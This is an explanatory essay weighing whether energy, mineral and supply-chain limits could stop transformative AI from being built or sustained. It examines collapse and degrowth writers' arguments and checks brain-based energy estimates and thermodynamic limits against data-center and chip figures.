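# Energy and resource limits as an argument that advanced AI cannot be built or sustained

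## What advanced AI needs: electricity, chips and materials

The resource argument against advanced AI is the view that scarce energy and minerals and fragile supply chains will stop the technology before it transforms the world, or soon afterwards. Most of its proponents write about the collapse of industrial societies or about degrowth, the deliberate shrinking of rich economies. Frontier AI models, which already exist, are the most capable at a given time and need the most computing to train. Transformative AI means AI able to change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The dispute is over whether the world has the resources to build transformative AI and keep it running.

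### Data centers, training and inference

Frontier models run in data centers, which are buildings or groups of buildings that house racks of computers, storage, network switches, cooling equipment, batteries and backup generators. The computers, called servers, use around 60% of the electricity on average, according to the International Energy Agency's report *Energy demand from AI*. Cooling uses from about 7% at efficient sites run by big technology companies to over 30% at less efficient ones that ordinary firms run for themselves. In an AI data center, the servers contain specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Less than half of the power reaches those chips, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI. Much of the rest is used to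 cool them.

The chips do two jobs, and the first is training. A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Recent frontier training takes around 10²⁶ calculations. Ostrovsky works out that everyone on Earth, doing one calculation a second, would need about 400 million years to finish. The final training run for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That figure excludes experiments and unreleased models, on which developers use several times as much computing.

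The second job is inference, or running the finished model for users. One chatbot answer takes something like 10¹⁴ calculations, so one training run takes as many calculations as roughly a trillion answers. A billion people asking three questions a day would reach that number in under a year, and ChatGPT alone had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. Ostrovsky estimates that answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. This is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more energy per request than a chatbot does.

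Developers want so much computing because a model with more adjustable numbers can pick up finer patterns. Such a model also needs more text to set those numbers well, and the extra numbers and extra text both multiply the calculations. Training with more computing, power and data has consistently improved performance, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and the computing used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about 10,000-fold in all. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Software improves as well, so researchers also use the term "effective compute" for computing power adjusted for better software, which measures what the hardware can achieve. Ostrovsky notes that the energy needed for a given level of capability is falling quickly, but that growth in the size of models has outweighed the savings.

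The resource argument relies heavily on the observed link between computing and capability, which might weaken. If capability stopped depending on scale, a shortage of electricity or chips would matter much less.

### From quartz to a powered rack

AI chips are made from silicon, one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. Smelters extract silicon metal from quartz-rich rock, and refiners turn some of it into an ultra-pure grade called polysilicon. *Silicon* (Schnebele, 2026) describes polysilicon as the feedstock for semiconductors and solar cells. Purifying the silicon is the hard part. The University of Illinois' *Computer creation and supply chains* explains that chipmakers expect it to be 99.999999999% pure, with at most one foreign atom in 100 billion, and that refiners reach this purity by turning the silicon into a gas and back into a solid.

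Crystal growers then melt the polysilicon in a crucible and let it solidify slowly into a single large crystal. The crucible is made of very pure fused quartz, none of which is meant to end up in the chip. Accounts of the supply chain easily confuse this use of quartz with its use as a raw material for silicon. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, finds no economic substitute for this high-purity quartz in most of its uses and only a few places that have it, including Spruce Pine in North Carolina. The tonnage is small compared with that of any major metal, but growers cannot make the crystals without crucibles.

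The wafer maker uses diamond wire to slice the crystal into wafers, thin discs usually 300 millimeters across, and polishes them smooth. A chip designer such as Nvidia spends a year or more designing the circuit, and a specialist firm turns the design into photomasks, which work like stencils. The wafers and photomasks then go to a fabrication plant, or fab. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the steps there. Machines deposit a thin film of material on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light through the photomask, printing the pattern onto the photoresist. Developing the photoresist opens gaps in it, and etching removes the material beneath the gaps. Another machine fires charged atoms into parts of the silicon to change how well those parts conduct electricity.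 This creates transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The fab repeats this cycle for each layer, then adds metal layers to wire the transistors together.

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps and can last more than three months. The finest patterns need light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, Li writes in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an explainer from ASML. ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print with this light, which is produced by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

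A saw cuts the finished wafer into separate chips, and the maker tests each one. AI processors compute faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data, so they need high-bandwidth memory, which memory makers build by stacking memory chips and wiring them vertically. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and this memory side by side on a shared base. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and the main type of advanced packaging, so neither step had much spare capacity.

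Assemblers mount the packaged chips on circuit boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack, a little over two meters tall, holds 72 of them and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in a conventional data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water. Cooling equipment outside then releases the heat to the air.

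Output along this chain grows only as fast as the slowest step, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says of the whole industry. Doubling the number of fabs does little to raise output if memory production stays the same.

### Power and energy

Power, measured here in gigawatts (GW), is the rate at which a site uses electricity, while energy, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the total it uses over a period. A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. The city of Seattle uses about 9 TWh a year, an average draw of roughly 1 GW.

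Stargate, the data center campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 GW at its peak. At that level all year, it would use 10.5 TWh. Because of idle hours and maintenance, Epoch AI estimates that data centers draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, which would put Stargate's annual use at 6.3–8.4 TWh. All the world's data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

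Writers on both sides of the debate confuse gigawatts with terawatt-hours. A shortage of gigawatts means too few power plants, cables and transformers at a certain place and hour, while a shortage of terawatt-hours means too little fuel, sunlight or wind over a whole year. A country can therefore have plenty of energy over the year and still be unable to switch on a new data center.

### Reserves and production rate

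Minerals have a similar pair of measures. Reserves are the quantity that miners could extract profitably at the time of the estimate, and the production rate is the quantity they mine each year. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) lists reserves of 980 million tons and mine production of 23 million tons a year. At that rate the reserves would last 43 years, but copper would not necessarily run out then, because reserves exclude copper that was unprofitable to extract when the estimate was made.

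A reserve figure alone cannot show when a metal will run out. The US Geological Survey describes reserves as a "working inventory". Companies explore and prove deposits only as far as their business needs require, and the total changes with prices, technology and new finds. In 1970 world copper reserves stood at about 280 million tons. Miners have since produced about 712 million tons, two and a half times that amount, yet reserves are now three and a half times what they were. The next fifty years may go differently. Ore grades fell at several American mines in 2025, and poorer ore means moving more rock for each ton of metal. For data centers built this decade, the production rate matters more than reserves, because their copper must come from mines that are already open.

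### The energy cost of energy

Getting energy takes energy. Oil companies burn fuel to drill, pump and refine, and a solar panel embodies the electricity that went into making it. Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy obtained from a source divided by the energy spent obtaining it. Suppose a society spends one unit of energy and gets E units back. One of those units has to pay for the next round, which leaves E − 1 out of every E for everything else:

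share left for society = (EROI − 1) / EROI = 1 − 1/EROI

At an EROI (energy return on investment) of 20, 95% of the energy produced is left for society to use. At 5 the share is 80%, and at 2 it is 50%. The share drops slowly when EROI is high and steeply when it is low. A fall in EROI from 40 to 20 lowers it by 2.5 percentage points, while a fall from 4 to 2 lowers it by 25. Energy analysts call the steep part the net energy cliff, and *What Do EROIs Measure?* (Norway and Cavalié, 2026) places its edge at an EROI of roughly 10 to 15.

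Much of the pessimism about industrial society rests on this curve, but analysts disagree on how to measure EROI. For example, an oil field might produce 100 units of energy, burn 25 to run its pumps, sell the other 75, and use 5 units from outside in the form of steel and equipment. If the 25 units count as a production loss, the EROI is 75/5, or 15. If they count as an investment, it is 75/30, or 2.5. The formula then puts society's share at 93% in the first case and 60% in the second. Norway and Cavalié argue for the first method when the question is how much energy society receives, and they find that published values for one system can differ by a factor of two or more.

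The formula also doesn't determine how much surplus a modern society needs. *The net energy cliff* (Resilience, 2008) reports that Charles Hall, the ecologist who originated the concept of EROI, thought American society would probably stop functioning if its overall EROI fell below five. At an EROI of five, four-fifths of the energy is still left over, so Hall's threshold depends on a judgment about what a complex society must use its surplus for. Norway and Cavalié call estimates of such a minimum speculative.

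### Three claims about limits

Collapse writers believe that industrial civilization is heading for an involuntary decline as the cheap fuels and rich ores that built it run down. They expect advanced chips to be among the early losses, because making them depends on so many other industries working at the same time. Degrowth writers believe that rich countries should deliberately use less energy and material and share what remains more fairly, because endless economic growth will wreck the living world. Many of them ask whether AI should get its share of a limited supply, regardless of what engineers could build. Evidence that the power and copper are available would count against the collapse writers' prediction, but it would settle little in the degrowth argument, which is about how resources should be used.

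The prediction itself comes in three strengths, which writers often run together:

- **Cannot be built:** limits prevent transformative AI from ever arriving.
- **Cannot be sustained:** transformative AI arrives, and limits then end it.
- **Will be slowed:** limits only delay it.

Each claim needs different evidence. The first is mainly about development, and depends on whether anyone can gather enough chips and power for long enough to make such a model. The second is mainly about inference and replacing chips. Chips wear out, and leading ones drop out of frontier training about four years after their release, by Epoch AI's count, though they stay in use for other work much longer. An AI economy would therefore need the whole supply chain, from quartz to server racks, to keep producing. The third claim is by far the easiest to support, and hardly anyone in the industry would deny it.

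It also matters whether a limit is a hard limit or a bottleneck. No amount of money, time or substitution can remove a hard limit. For example, an energy source with an EROI below one uses more energy than it supplies, so no subsidy can make it run a society. A bottleneck is a shortage that delays growth until supply expands or users find a way round it. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which the IEA expects to last through at least the end of 2027, is a bottleneck. So is the wait for a grid connection in the United States. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the country has the electricity but lacks a quick way to connect new sites to it.

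A hard limit that takes effect early enough could establish either of the two stronger claims, that advanced AI cannot be built or that it cannot be sustained. A bottleneck alone establishes only the third claim. To get from a bottleneck to either of the stronger ones, a writer has to add that the industries that would normally clear it will fail, as writers who predict collapse do.

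## The argument as collapse and degrowth writers make it

Collapse and degrowth writers mostly discuss AI in newsletters, podcasts and short essays, where they rarely set out a complete case that it will fail. A reader can put one together from their work, though. It has four premises:

1. AI needs growing amounts of energy and materials.
2. The supply of energy and materials cannot keep growing, or will shrink.
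3. Efficiency and substitution will not close the gap.
4. The shortage takes hold before AI becomes transformative.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should conclude that transformative AI cannot be built. The first three alone support only weaker conclusions. AI's growth will slow if supplies stop growing, and if supplies shrink a lot, the world may be unable to sustain transformative AI that has already been built. The first premise alone supports none of these three conclusions, because many industries have needed growing inputs and got them.

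Almost all of these writers assert the first premise, and most assert some form of the second and third. Far fewer assert the fourth. Richard Heinberg and Nate Hagens, two of the best-known, have each come close to asserting it but hedged.

### AI as a heavy industry

In *$9 Trillion Collapse Machine*, a spring 2026 article in Truthdig, Alistair Alexander argues that AI is more like a heavy industry than a digital platform. Every new user needs more computing, which takes more energy and materials. Alexander thinks that companies trying to expand it at the speed of a social media startup are overstretching supply chains, power grids and capital markets all at once. His evidence is a run of current shortages, from helium to gas turbines, some of which that year's war in the Gulf caused or made worse. He expects collapse rather than delay because makers of advanced technology depend on guaranteed,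 precisely timed deliveries of specialized parts, and a few broken commitments could bring down the whole system.

Hagens, who hosts a podcast about energy and the future of industrial society, makes a similar point against Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data center. In *A Country of Geniuses*, Hagens (2026) replies that a country also has a metabolism, and that Amodei's 20,000-word essay contains almost nothing about energy, water or materials.

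Steve Bull gives the longest list of AI's physical needs in *Today's Contemplation*, the 263rd part of a series called "Collapse Cometh". He assesses AI with his questionnaire for technologies promoted as ways to rescue industrial society. He traces the hardware from copper and quartz mines to informal scrapyards and notes that data centers replace it every two to four years, so his list covers sustaining AI as well as building it.

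Bull also calls AI a "net energy sink". He puts the energy return on investment (EROI) a society needs at about 10 to 14, or about 3 for bare survival, and thinks the ratio of energy AI saves to energy it uses is almost certainly well below 3 and often below 1. He offers no calculation, and he admits that EROI is a measure for energy sources, which AI is not. A more serious problem is that hospitals and schools would fail the same test, since hardly anything people do with energy gives the energy back. A society runs such things on its surplus energy, so what matters is how much of that surplus AI takes. Kolasi and Damiani (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Global Energy, Emissions, Water Use, and More*, put AI at roughly 1.1% of the world's energy demand, and they believe earlier estimates of its climate footprint were far too low. Energy use on that scale might be wasteful, but it's hard to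 see it exhausting the surplus.

### Supplies that cannot grow

The second premise has long been central to the collapse literature. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi applies it to *The Last Economy*, a 2025 book in which the entrepreneur Emad Mostaque treats scarcity as something intelligence can eliminate. "Smart or not, an AI needs resources, just as we do," Bardi writes. He adds that growth cannot go on forever on a finite planet, and that complex systems under stress tend to decline faster than they grew. He calls this faster decline the Seneca Effect, after the Roman philosopher who made the same observation.

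All of this could be true and still leave the fate of AI open, because knowing that growth must end someday is not enough to predict how far it will go in the next ten years. Bardi criticizes Mostaque for talking about stable futures without a model, with "no stocks and flows", but Bardi's own review has no model of AI's resource use and gives no date by which the limits should stop AI. He ends by saying that "perhaps" AIs could grasp the world's problems better than people can.

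In *Running on Empty*, Robson reports an article's argument that copper, which every data center needs, is "hitting hard physical and geological limits". This claim is much stronger than saying that mines are slow to open. It would need evidence about how much copper miners can ever extract, which a figure for current reserves cannot provide.

Tom Murphy, a physicist who writes the blog Do the Math, considers the longest timescale. He argues that modernity, meaning everything since farming began, will end itself, and that the process will probably start this century. He thinks it is reasonable to bet on a return to a non-industrial way of life within a couple of centuries. He reasons that modern societies depend on materials that no ecological cycle replaces, and are damaging the living world that supports them. He says little about AI, and in an October 2024 essay he mentions machine takeover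 only in passing, as a "fantasy" that betrays "the deepest ecological ignorance".

If Murphy is right, AI will disappear along with the rest of industry, so his view supports the claim that AI cannot be sustained. It offers much less support for the claim that AI cannot be built. Murphy complains that technological optimists think only in decades, which is a fair criticism of anyone who expects modernity to last forever. But decades are enough time to build transformative AI, which could arrive in the 2030s, change the world and still disappear when Murphy predicts.

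A general shortage of energy or water would not necessarily leave AI companies short. The Honest Sorcerer, a pseudonymous newsletter writer who has worked in manufacturing and supply chains for twenty years, says in a postscript to *The AI Takeover Has Arrived* that nobody knows where data centers will find enough natural gas, or enough water in the desert, by as early as 2030. He expects governments to keep them running by labeling them critical to national security and diverting water and electricity from everyone else. Hagens observes that data centers are already outbidding other users in parts of the United States.

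A small industry that has priority access to energy can grow for a long time while the total supply shrinks. If the world's energy supply fell by 2% a year for ten years, it would end up about 18% smaller. If AI's share rose from 1.1% to 5% over the same decade, AI would have about 3.7 times as much energy as it had at the start, while households and other industries would have less.

Collapse writers answer that a government can guarantee electricity to a chip factory, but this doesn't help if the factory's chemical supplier has gone bankrupt. Bull stresses that AI depends on a worldwide supply chain with very few alternatives at some steps, and says that a disruption at any of them spreads to the rest. On this view, a general contraction would hurt AI early, however much priority it had. The answer is reasonable, but it makes broken supply chains the threat, so the amount of energy or copper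 left in the world matters less.

### Efficiency and the rebound effect

These writers usually answer the obvious objection, that efficiency will prevent shortages, with the rebound effect: when efficiency makes something cheaper, people may use so much more of it that total use rises. They generally call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed it with coal. Bull thinks it is operating "at full force" in AI. *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs* (2026), from the French think tank The Shift Project, is more measured. It reports that data centers have become more efficient, but that the supply of computing has grown so quickly that electricity use has still accelerated. Alexander goes too far when he writes that AI has no economies of scale at all. The energy needed for a given level of capability has been falling fast.

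These writers pay less attention to substitution. Bull says that hopes of shrinking AI's footprint rest on technologies that do not yet exist at scale, such as fusion power, room-temperature superconductors, chips that use very little power and complete recycling of semiconductors. He is right about those technologies, but companies short of power usually turn to more ordinary substitutes. Alexander reports that American data centers that cannot get enough electricity from the grid are building their own gas-fired plants, some of which run on converted jet engines because purpose-built turbines are scarce. He rightly presents this as a sign of strain and pollution, but it also shows companies working around shortages.

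The rebound effect is hard to reconcile with the second premise. Total energy use can rise only if supply rises too, so supply is still growing for as long as the rebound continues. The extra energy is also used to run more AI. The rebound effect therefore supports the claim that AI will do more environmental damage, but it gives no reason to think that AI will fail.

Heinberg reconciles the two. A senior fellow of the Post Carbon Institute who died in July 2026, he wrote fourteen books, many of them about energy and its limits. In *If You're Driving Off a Cliff, Do You Need a Faster Car?* (2023), an essay for the website Resilience, he describes AI as the latest in a series of accelerators that includes money, metal weapons, communication tools and fossil fuels. Fossil fuels helped raise both the human population and energy use per person eightfold in two centuries. He argues that AI would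 speed everything up again, so that resources run down faster and societies have less time to change direction.

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founder of the Consilience Project and a frequent guest on Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, says that oil companies already use AI to interpret seismic data and make extraction cheaper. This adds to the energy supply in the short run. It may also bring depletion sooner, but AI developers would have the extra energy in the meantime.

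### Whether the limits come first

The argument therefore depends on timing, and the bluntest statements about timing come from readers' comments. Alice Friedemann, who writes the blog Energy Skeptic, commented on one of Heinberg's essays that she was "not the least bit worried about AI", except that its growing use of power might bring down the electric grid. She also thinks that AI will never come near the abilities of the human brain, so energy is not her only reason for not worrying. Another reader, Jan Steinman, wrote that when fossil fuels go, "AI will necessarily go away, too." Steinman is claiming that AI cannot be sustained, but gives no date for when it will end.

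*What Are Data Centers For?*, from the newsletter Degrowth Is the Answer, has the strongest wording of the essays. It says that the laws of thermodynamics, the end of the AI stock craze and people's need for air and water "will" stop the data-center boom.

The first of these causes is physical, but the essay contains no calculation to show which law of thermodynamics the planned data centers would break. The second is financial. A crash could cancel many projects, but the finished chips, power plants and buildings would remain for a new owner to buy cheaply. The third is political, and the essay cites actual events to support it. About 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure requiring their local government to get voters' permission before agreeing to more data centers, and Virginia's Senate has proposed ending a tax exemption for the industry. In Maine, however, the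 governor vetoed a moratorium on large sites. Opposition like this can slow construction or move it elsewhere. The essay predicts that companies will cancel plans and that some data centers will turn back into warehouses, but it does not consider whether transformative AI might arrive before then.

Hagens has come closer to the fourth premise than most. In 2024 he introduced a podcast conversation in which Schmachtenberger described AI companies racing to build machines that could outdo people at everything and might end biological life. Hagens said he expected energy and other limits to arrive before any of this happened, and added, "but I defer to him on this topic." The fourth premise requires a prediction of this kind, but Hagens made his in a single sentence of a spoken introduction.

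By February 2026 Hagens had stopped predicting the order. He reports, without disputing it, Amodei's view that powerful AI is moderately plausible within one to two years and highly plausible within three. He expects constraints to appear in permits, grid capacity, fuel costs, regional water stress and political turmoil, all of which are, or at least begin as, bottlenecks. He asks whether the 10–20% annual economic growth that Amodei hopes will follow powerful AI is physically impossible, but transformative AI could exist without that growth.

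Hagens describes himself as "a peak oil, biodiversity, systems guy" and says that AI is changing the calculations about everything else. He now thinks that either AI is here to stay or the attempt to build it will bring on the Great Simplification, his name for the contraction he expects in industrial society. The second possibility keeps the idea of limits but makes AI the trigger. In a passage he labels as speculation, he also allows that AI might generate enough new wealth for heavily indebted governments to survive "in some new form". AI would then delay the collapse that was supposed to prevent AI from being built or sustained. His view has changed since 2024, but less than it first appears, because he had already deferred to Schmachtenberger.

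Heinberg (2025) is just as cautious. In *AI Utopia, AI Apocalypse, and AI Reality*, he says that he has trained himself to look for limits, and that limits "may" prevent AI from becoming "an all-powerful grim reaper". He doubts the promised utopia for the same reason. He discusses the environmental limits to AI in only one sentence.

Heinberg relies mainly on a different limit, the quality of data, which he calls crucial and inherent in the technology. Language models learn from text that people have written. As AI produces more of the available text, new models learn increasingly from the output of older ones, and their errors may accumulate. Researchers call this model collapse. Heinberg predicts that companies and governments will invest heavily for a few years and society will come to depend on AI, and that the systems' output will then degenerate into nonsense. He expects that people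 will then have to live without AI or confine it to limited tasks.

This claim that AI cannot be sustained rests on a cause unrelated to electricity or copper, so resolving every question about energy would not refute it, and a severe energy shortage would not confirm it. The forecast has fared poorly so far, as frontier models kept improving in the year and a half after Heinberg wrote. The Honest Sorcerer, who is on Heinberg's side of the debate, says that he had "seriously underestimated" AI and how fast it was developing, having long thought that language models produced nothing useful.

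The Honest Sorcerer has since described a scenario that departs from the usual argument that scarcity will stop AI before it matters. In his scenario, AI works well enough for companies to dismiss a small percentage of their best-paid staff. Those people stop spending, companies lose sales and automate further, and the economy shrinks by 10–15%. Shortages of oil, fertilizer and other goods make the fall worse. He calls this a warning, not a prediction.

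Despite its title, Alexander's article in Truthdig also leaves the outcome open at the end. He writes that AI may collapse as a financial bubble, or it may reach "some kind of terrifying inflection point" and threaten society and nature by succeeding. He calls both outcomes collapse. He considers transformative AI possible but does not say whether it will arrive.

The economist Servaas Storm, of Delft University of Technology, separates resource limits from technical ones more clearly. He expects waits for grid connections, shortages of labor and materials, and resistance from regulators to keep suppliers from building data centers as fast as AI companies want. He also thinks the companies are wrong to expect human-level AI from ever more chips, but he attributes that failure to the technology and only the delay to resources. Heinberg's essay makes much the same distinction, though he doesn't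 draw attention to it.

### Bans, treaties and caps

Some of the writers who expect limits also want governments to impose them. In *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2024), another essay for Resilience, Heinberg calls for a total ban on AI. He proposes a global treaty to identify the technical elements that make AI possible and forbid research on them. He admits this would be an enormous undertaking and offers three precedents: the suppression of early coal-based industry in China about a thousand years ago, Japan's restrictions on guns under the Tokugawa shoguns, and the 1980s agreement to phase out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He repeated his support for a ban in 2025, in the same essay where he says limits may hold AI back. Hagens calls for agreements modeled on nuclear treaties.

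These proposals are hard to reconcile with confidence in the fourth premise, because nobody would need a treaty to prevent dangerous AI if shortages were sure to stop it first. Heinberg writes that people will no longer be in charge if they wait until AI has developed further, which he could not have written if he had been counting on the power supply to fail before then.

The best reply is that restraint can be necessary even if limits would eventually stop AI development, because dangerous AI could come first. Even someone who gives limits a 70% chance of arriving before dangerous AI is left with a 30% chance that they won't, which is plenty of reason to want a treaty. Limits also take effect through shortages and breakdowns, and the people who suffer from these have little say in what they lose.

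Heinberg has a further reason of his own for wanting AI banned. He thinks people already have far too much power over the rest of nature, and that AI gives them more. Even a modest AI industry that only helped companies mine and drill faster would be bad on those grounds. He can therefore consistently support a ban whether or not transformative AI ever arrives.

Anyone who makes this reply must treat the fourth premise as uncertain. Friedemann doesn't treat it as uncertain, and her position is consistent because she sees little to fear from AI and asks for no ban. Heinberg and Hagens are consistent too, but nobody can cite them as authorities for the view that scarcity will reliably prevent transformative AI.

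Degrowth writers do not need the fourth premise. The newsletter Degrowth Is the Answer predicts that AI will shrink "by disaster or design", and clearly favours design. Jancovici and Ferreboeuf (2025), who work at The Shift Project, propose that European governments cap the electricity that digital technology may use over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, after a public debate about which uses are desirable on ethical as well as environmental grounds.

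## Calculations from physics and the human brain

Collapse writers rarely calculate how much power advanced AI would need. Stiefel and Coggan (2023) made the fullest attempt in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. They estimate that a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans, would need about a thousand times the generating capacity of the United States on their most generous assumptions, and trillions of times that capacity on their preferred ones. They conclude that nobody is likely to build one with present chip technology in the foreseeable future. They don't think it is impossible in principle, and suggest that one might be built with machines that compute more like living tissue.

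Superintelligence is also a higher bar than transformative AI, so their argument could be sound and still leave transformative AI within reach.

### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan call their formula the Erasi equation, short for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

- **E(brain)** is the power a human brain uses, which they put at 12 watts.
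- **f** is how many times more power a computer needs than a brain to do the same computing. They use 2.7 × 10¹³, or 27 trillion.
- **G** is the number of human brains the machine has to match. They use the world's population, 8 billion.
- **s** is how far the machine has to surpass those brains. They use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

Multiplying these gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. American power plants had a capacity of 1.2 × 10¹² watts in February 2022. If the machine has to surpass only one brain, G is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, still about 800 times American capacity.

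The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so Stiefel and Coggan scale the power up to 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a living brain, so they multiply by that factor too.

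Dividing 2.7 GW by 12 watts gives 225 million, but they write 900 million, so their f is four times too high on their own figures. The answer is so large that this error makes no important difference.

The brain's own power use cancels out of the equation, because E(brain) × f is the power of a computer that simulates one brain in real time. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the more usual figure of about 20 watts for the brain, but using it would lower f in the same proportion and leave the answer unchanged. If anything, the 20-watt figure is evidence against a hard limit, because it shows that a physical system can think as well as a human on that little power. It is still an open question how close silicon can come to that efficiency.

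### Changing the inputs

Stiefel and Coggan invite readers to try other values. The table changes one input at a time and keeps their published values for the rest, except in the last row, which changes two.

| Change | Power needed (watts) | Multiple of US capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 trillion |
| Correct the slip in f | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 trillion |
| Equal humanity instead of tripling it | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 trillion |
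| Make hardware 200 times more efficient | 3.9 × 10²² | 32 billion |
| Simulate simplified neurons | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 9 million |
| Surpass one brain, not 8 billion | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ | 810 |
| Match the brain's computing without simulating it | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 140 |
| Make both of the last two changes | 21,000 | less than a ten-millionth |

The most important assumption is that a machine must simulate the brain. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must carry out the same amount of computation. They compare this to a car and an ox, which are built differently but do the same work when pulling a cart a given distance. But their figure comes from a simulation, and a computer that simulated an ox down to its molecules would use far more energy than a car. Sandberg (2016) had already made the main objection in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. An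 AI designed from scratch might process higher-level representations directly, without the billions of neural firings that produce them in a brain. Its energy needs might then have little to do with the energy needed to simulate a brain.

The power needed to simulate a brain depends enormously on the level of detail. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model of 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, running on 14,012 GPUs. It took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. If we assume that each GPU and its share of the other equipment drew 500 watts, the machine drew 7 megawatts. Running the model in real time would then take about 455 megawatts, and tripling that gives 1.4 gigawatts, close to the peak draw planned for the Stargate campus in Texas. Stiefel and Coggan argue that simplified neurons "will certainly not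 suffice". They may be right, but although they list biological processes missing from such models, they don't show that intelligence depends on them.

A faster brain simulation is, on its speed alone, limited evidence against these calculations, because the speed can come partly from a larger machine that draws more power. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that a detailed model of the mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. That is about 900 times faster than Blue Brain. But Fugaku is a far bigger machine and draws around 30 megawatts at full load, so the energy used per simulated second fell only about eightfold.

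The table's second-last row leaves out the simulation and covers only performing as many calculations as a brain does. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates this at about 10¹⁶ a second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, does about 10¹⁵ a second on 700 watts, so ten of them would match a brain on 7 kilowatts. Three brains' worth would take 21 kilowatts, less than a quarter of the power one modern AI rack draws. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but even if it were that much too low, three brains' worth would take 2.1 megawatts, which is still a small data center.

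The second big assumption is that one machine must outperform all of humanity. Most of those 8 billion brains spend their time running individual lives, which an AI would not need to reproduce. But a smaller population can still need a lot of power. Hagens complained that Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" had no metabolism, and this method can be used to estimate its power use. Fifty million brains at 7 kilowatts each would take 350 GW for the chips alone, or 29% of American generating capacity. If a brain does 10¹⁸ calculations a second, the figure would be 35,000 GW, more than the world's present energy use. Energy could therefore limit how many such minds run at once, even if building the first one is easy.

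Hardware efficiency matters least of the three. But with the brain-sized estimate of computing, a 200-fold improvement in efficiency would cut the power needed to surpass all 8 billion people to 840 GW, which is below US generating capacity.

AI systems have become useful without meeting any of these conditions. In 2023 Stiefel and Coggan regarded chatbots as programs that recombine training data. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes how, by early 2026, coding agents were reading bug reports, searching large bodies of code for the cause, writing a fix and checking that it worked. Dettmers's team turned an existing model into such an agent with 32 GPUs at first and 96 later, without simulating a brain. The world's data centers averaged about 55 GW in total in 2025, roughly 1/17,000 of the power Stiefel and Coggan think an AI would need to surpass a single person.

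A coding agent is not a superintelligence, so it does not refute their conclusion. But they also assume that two systems can be equally intelligent only if they perform equally complex computations, so nothing a simpler machine achieved could count against them. AI counts as transformative because of its effects, and the economy would change just as much if the machine causing them were simple.

### The Landauer limit

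Thermodynamics offers a firmer starting point than the brain. A memory cell that might hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. The second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses, which means releasing heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

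An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers, which is 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. This comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because one operation erases many bits. *Scenarios and branch points* estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers erases between N and N log N bits, or 16 to 64 bits for the H100. By that estimate, the H100 uses 4 million to 15 million times the minimum energy.

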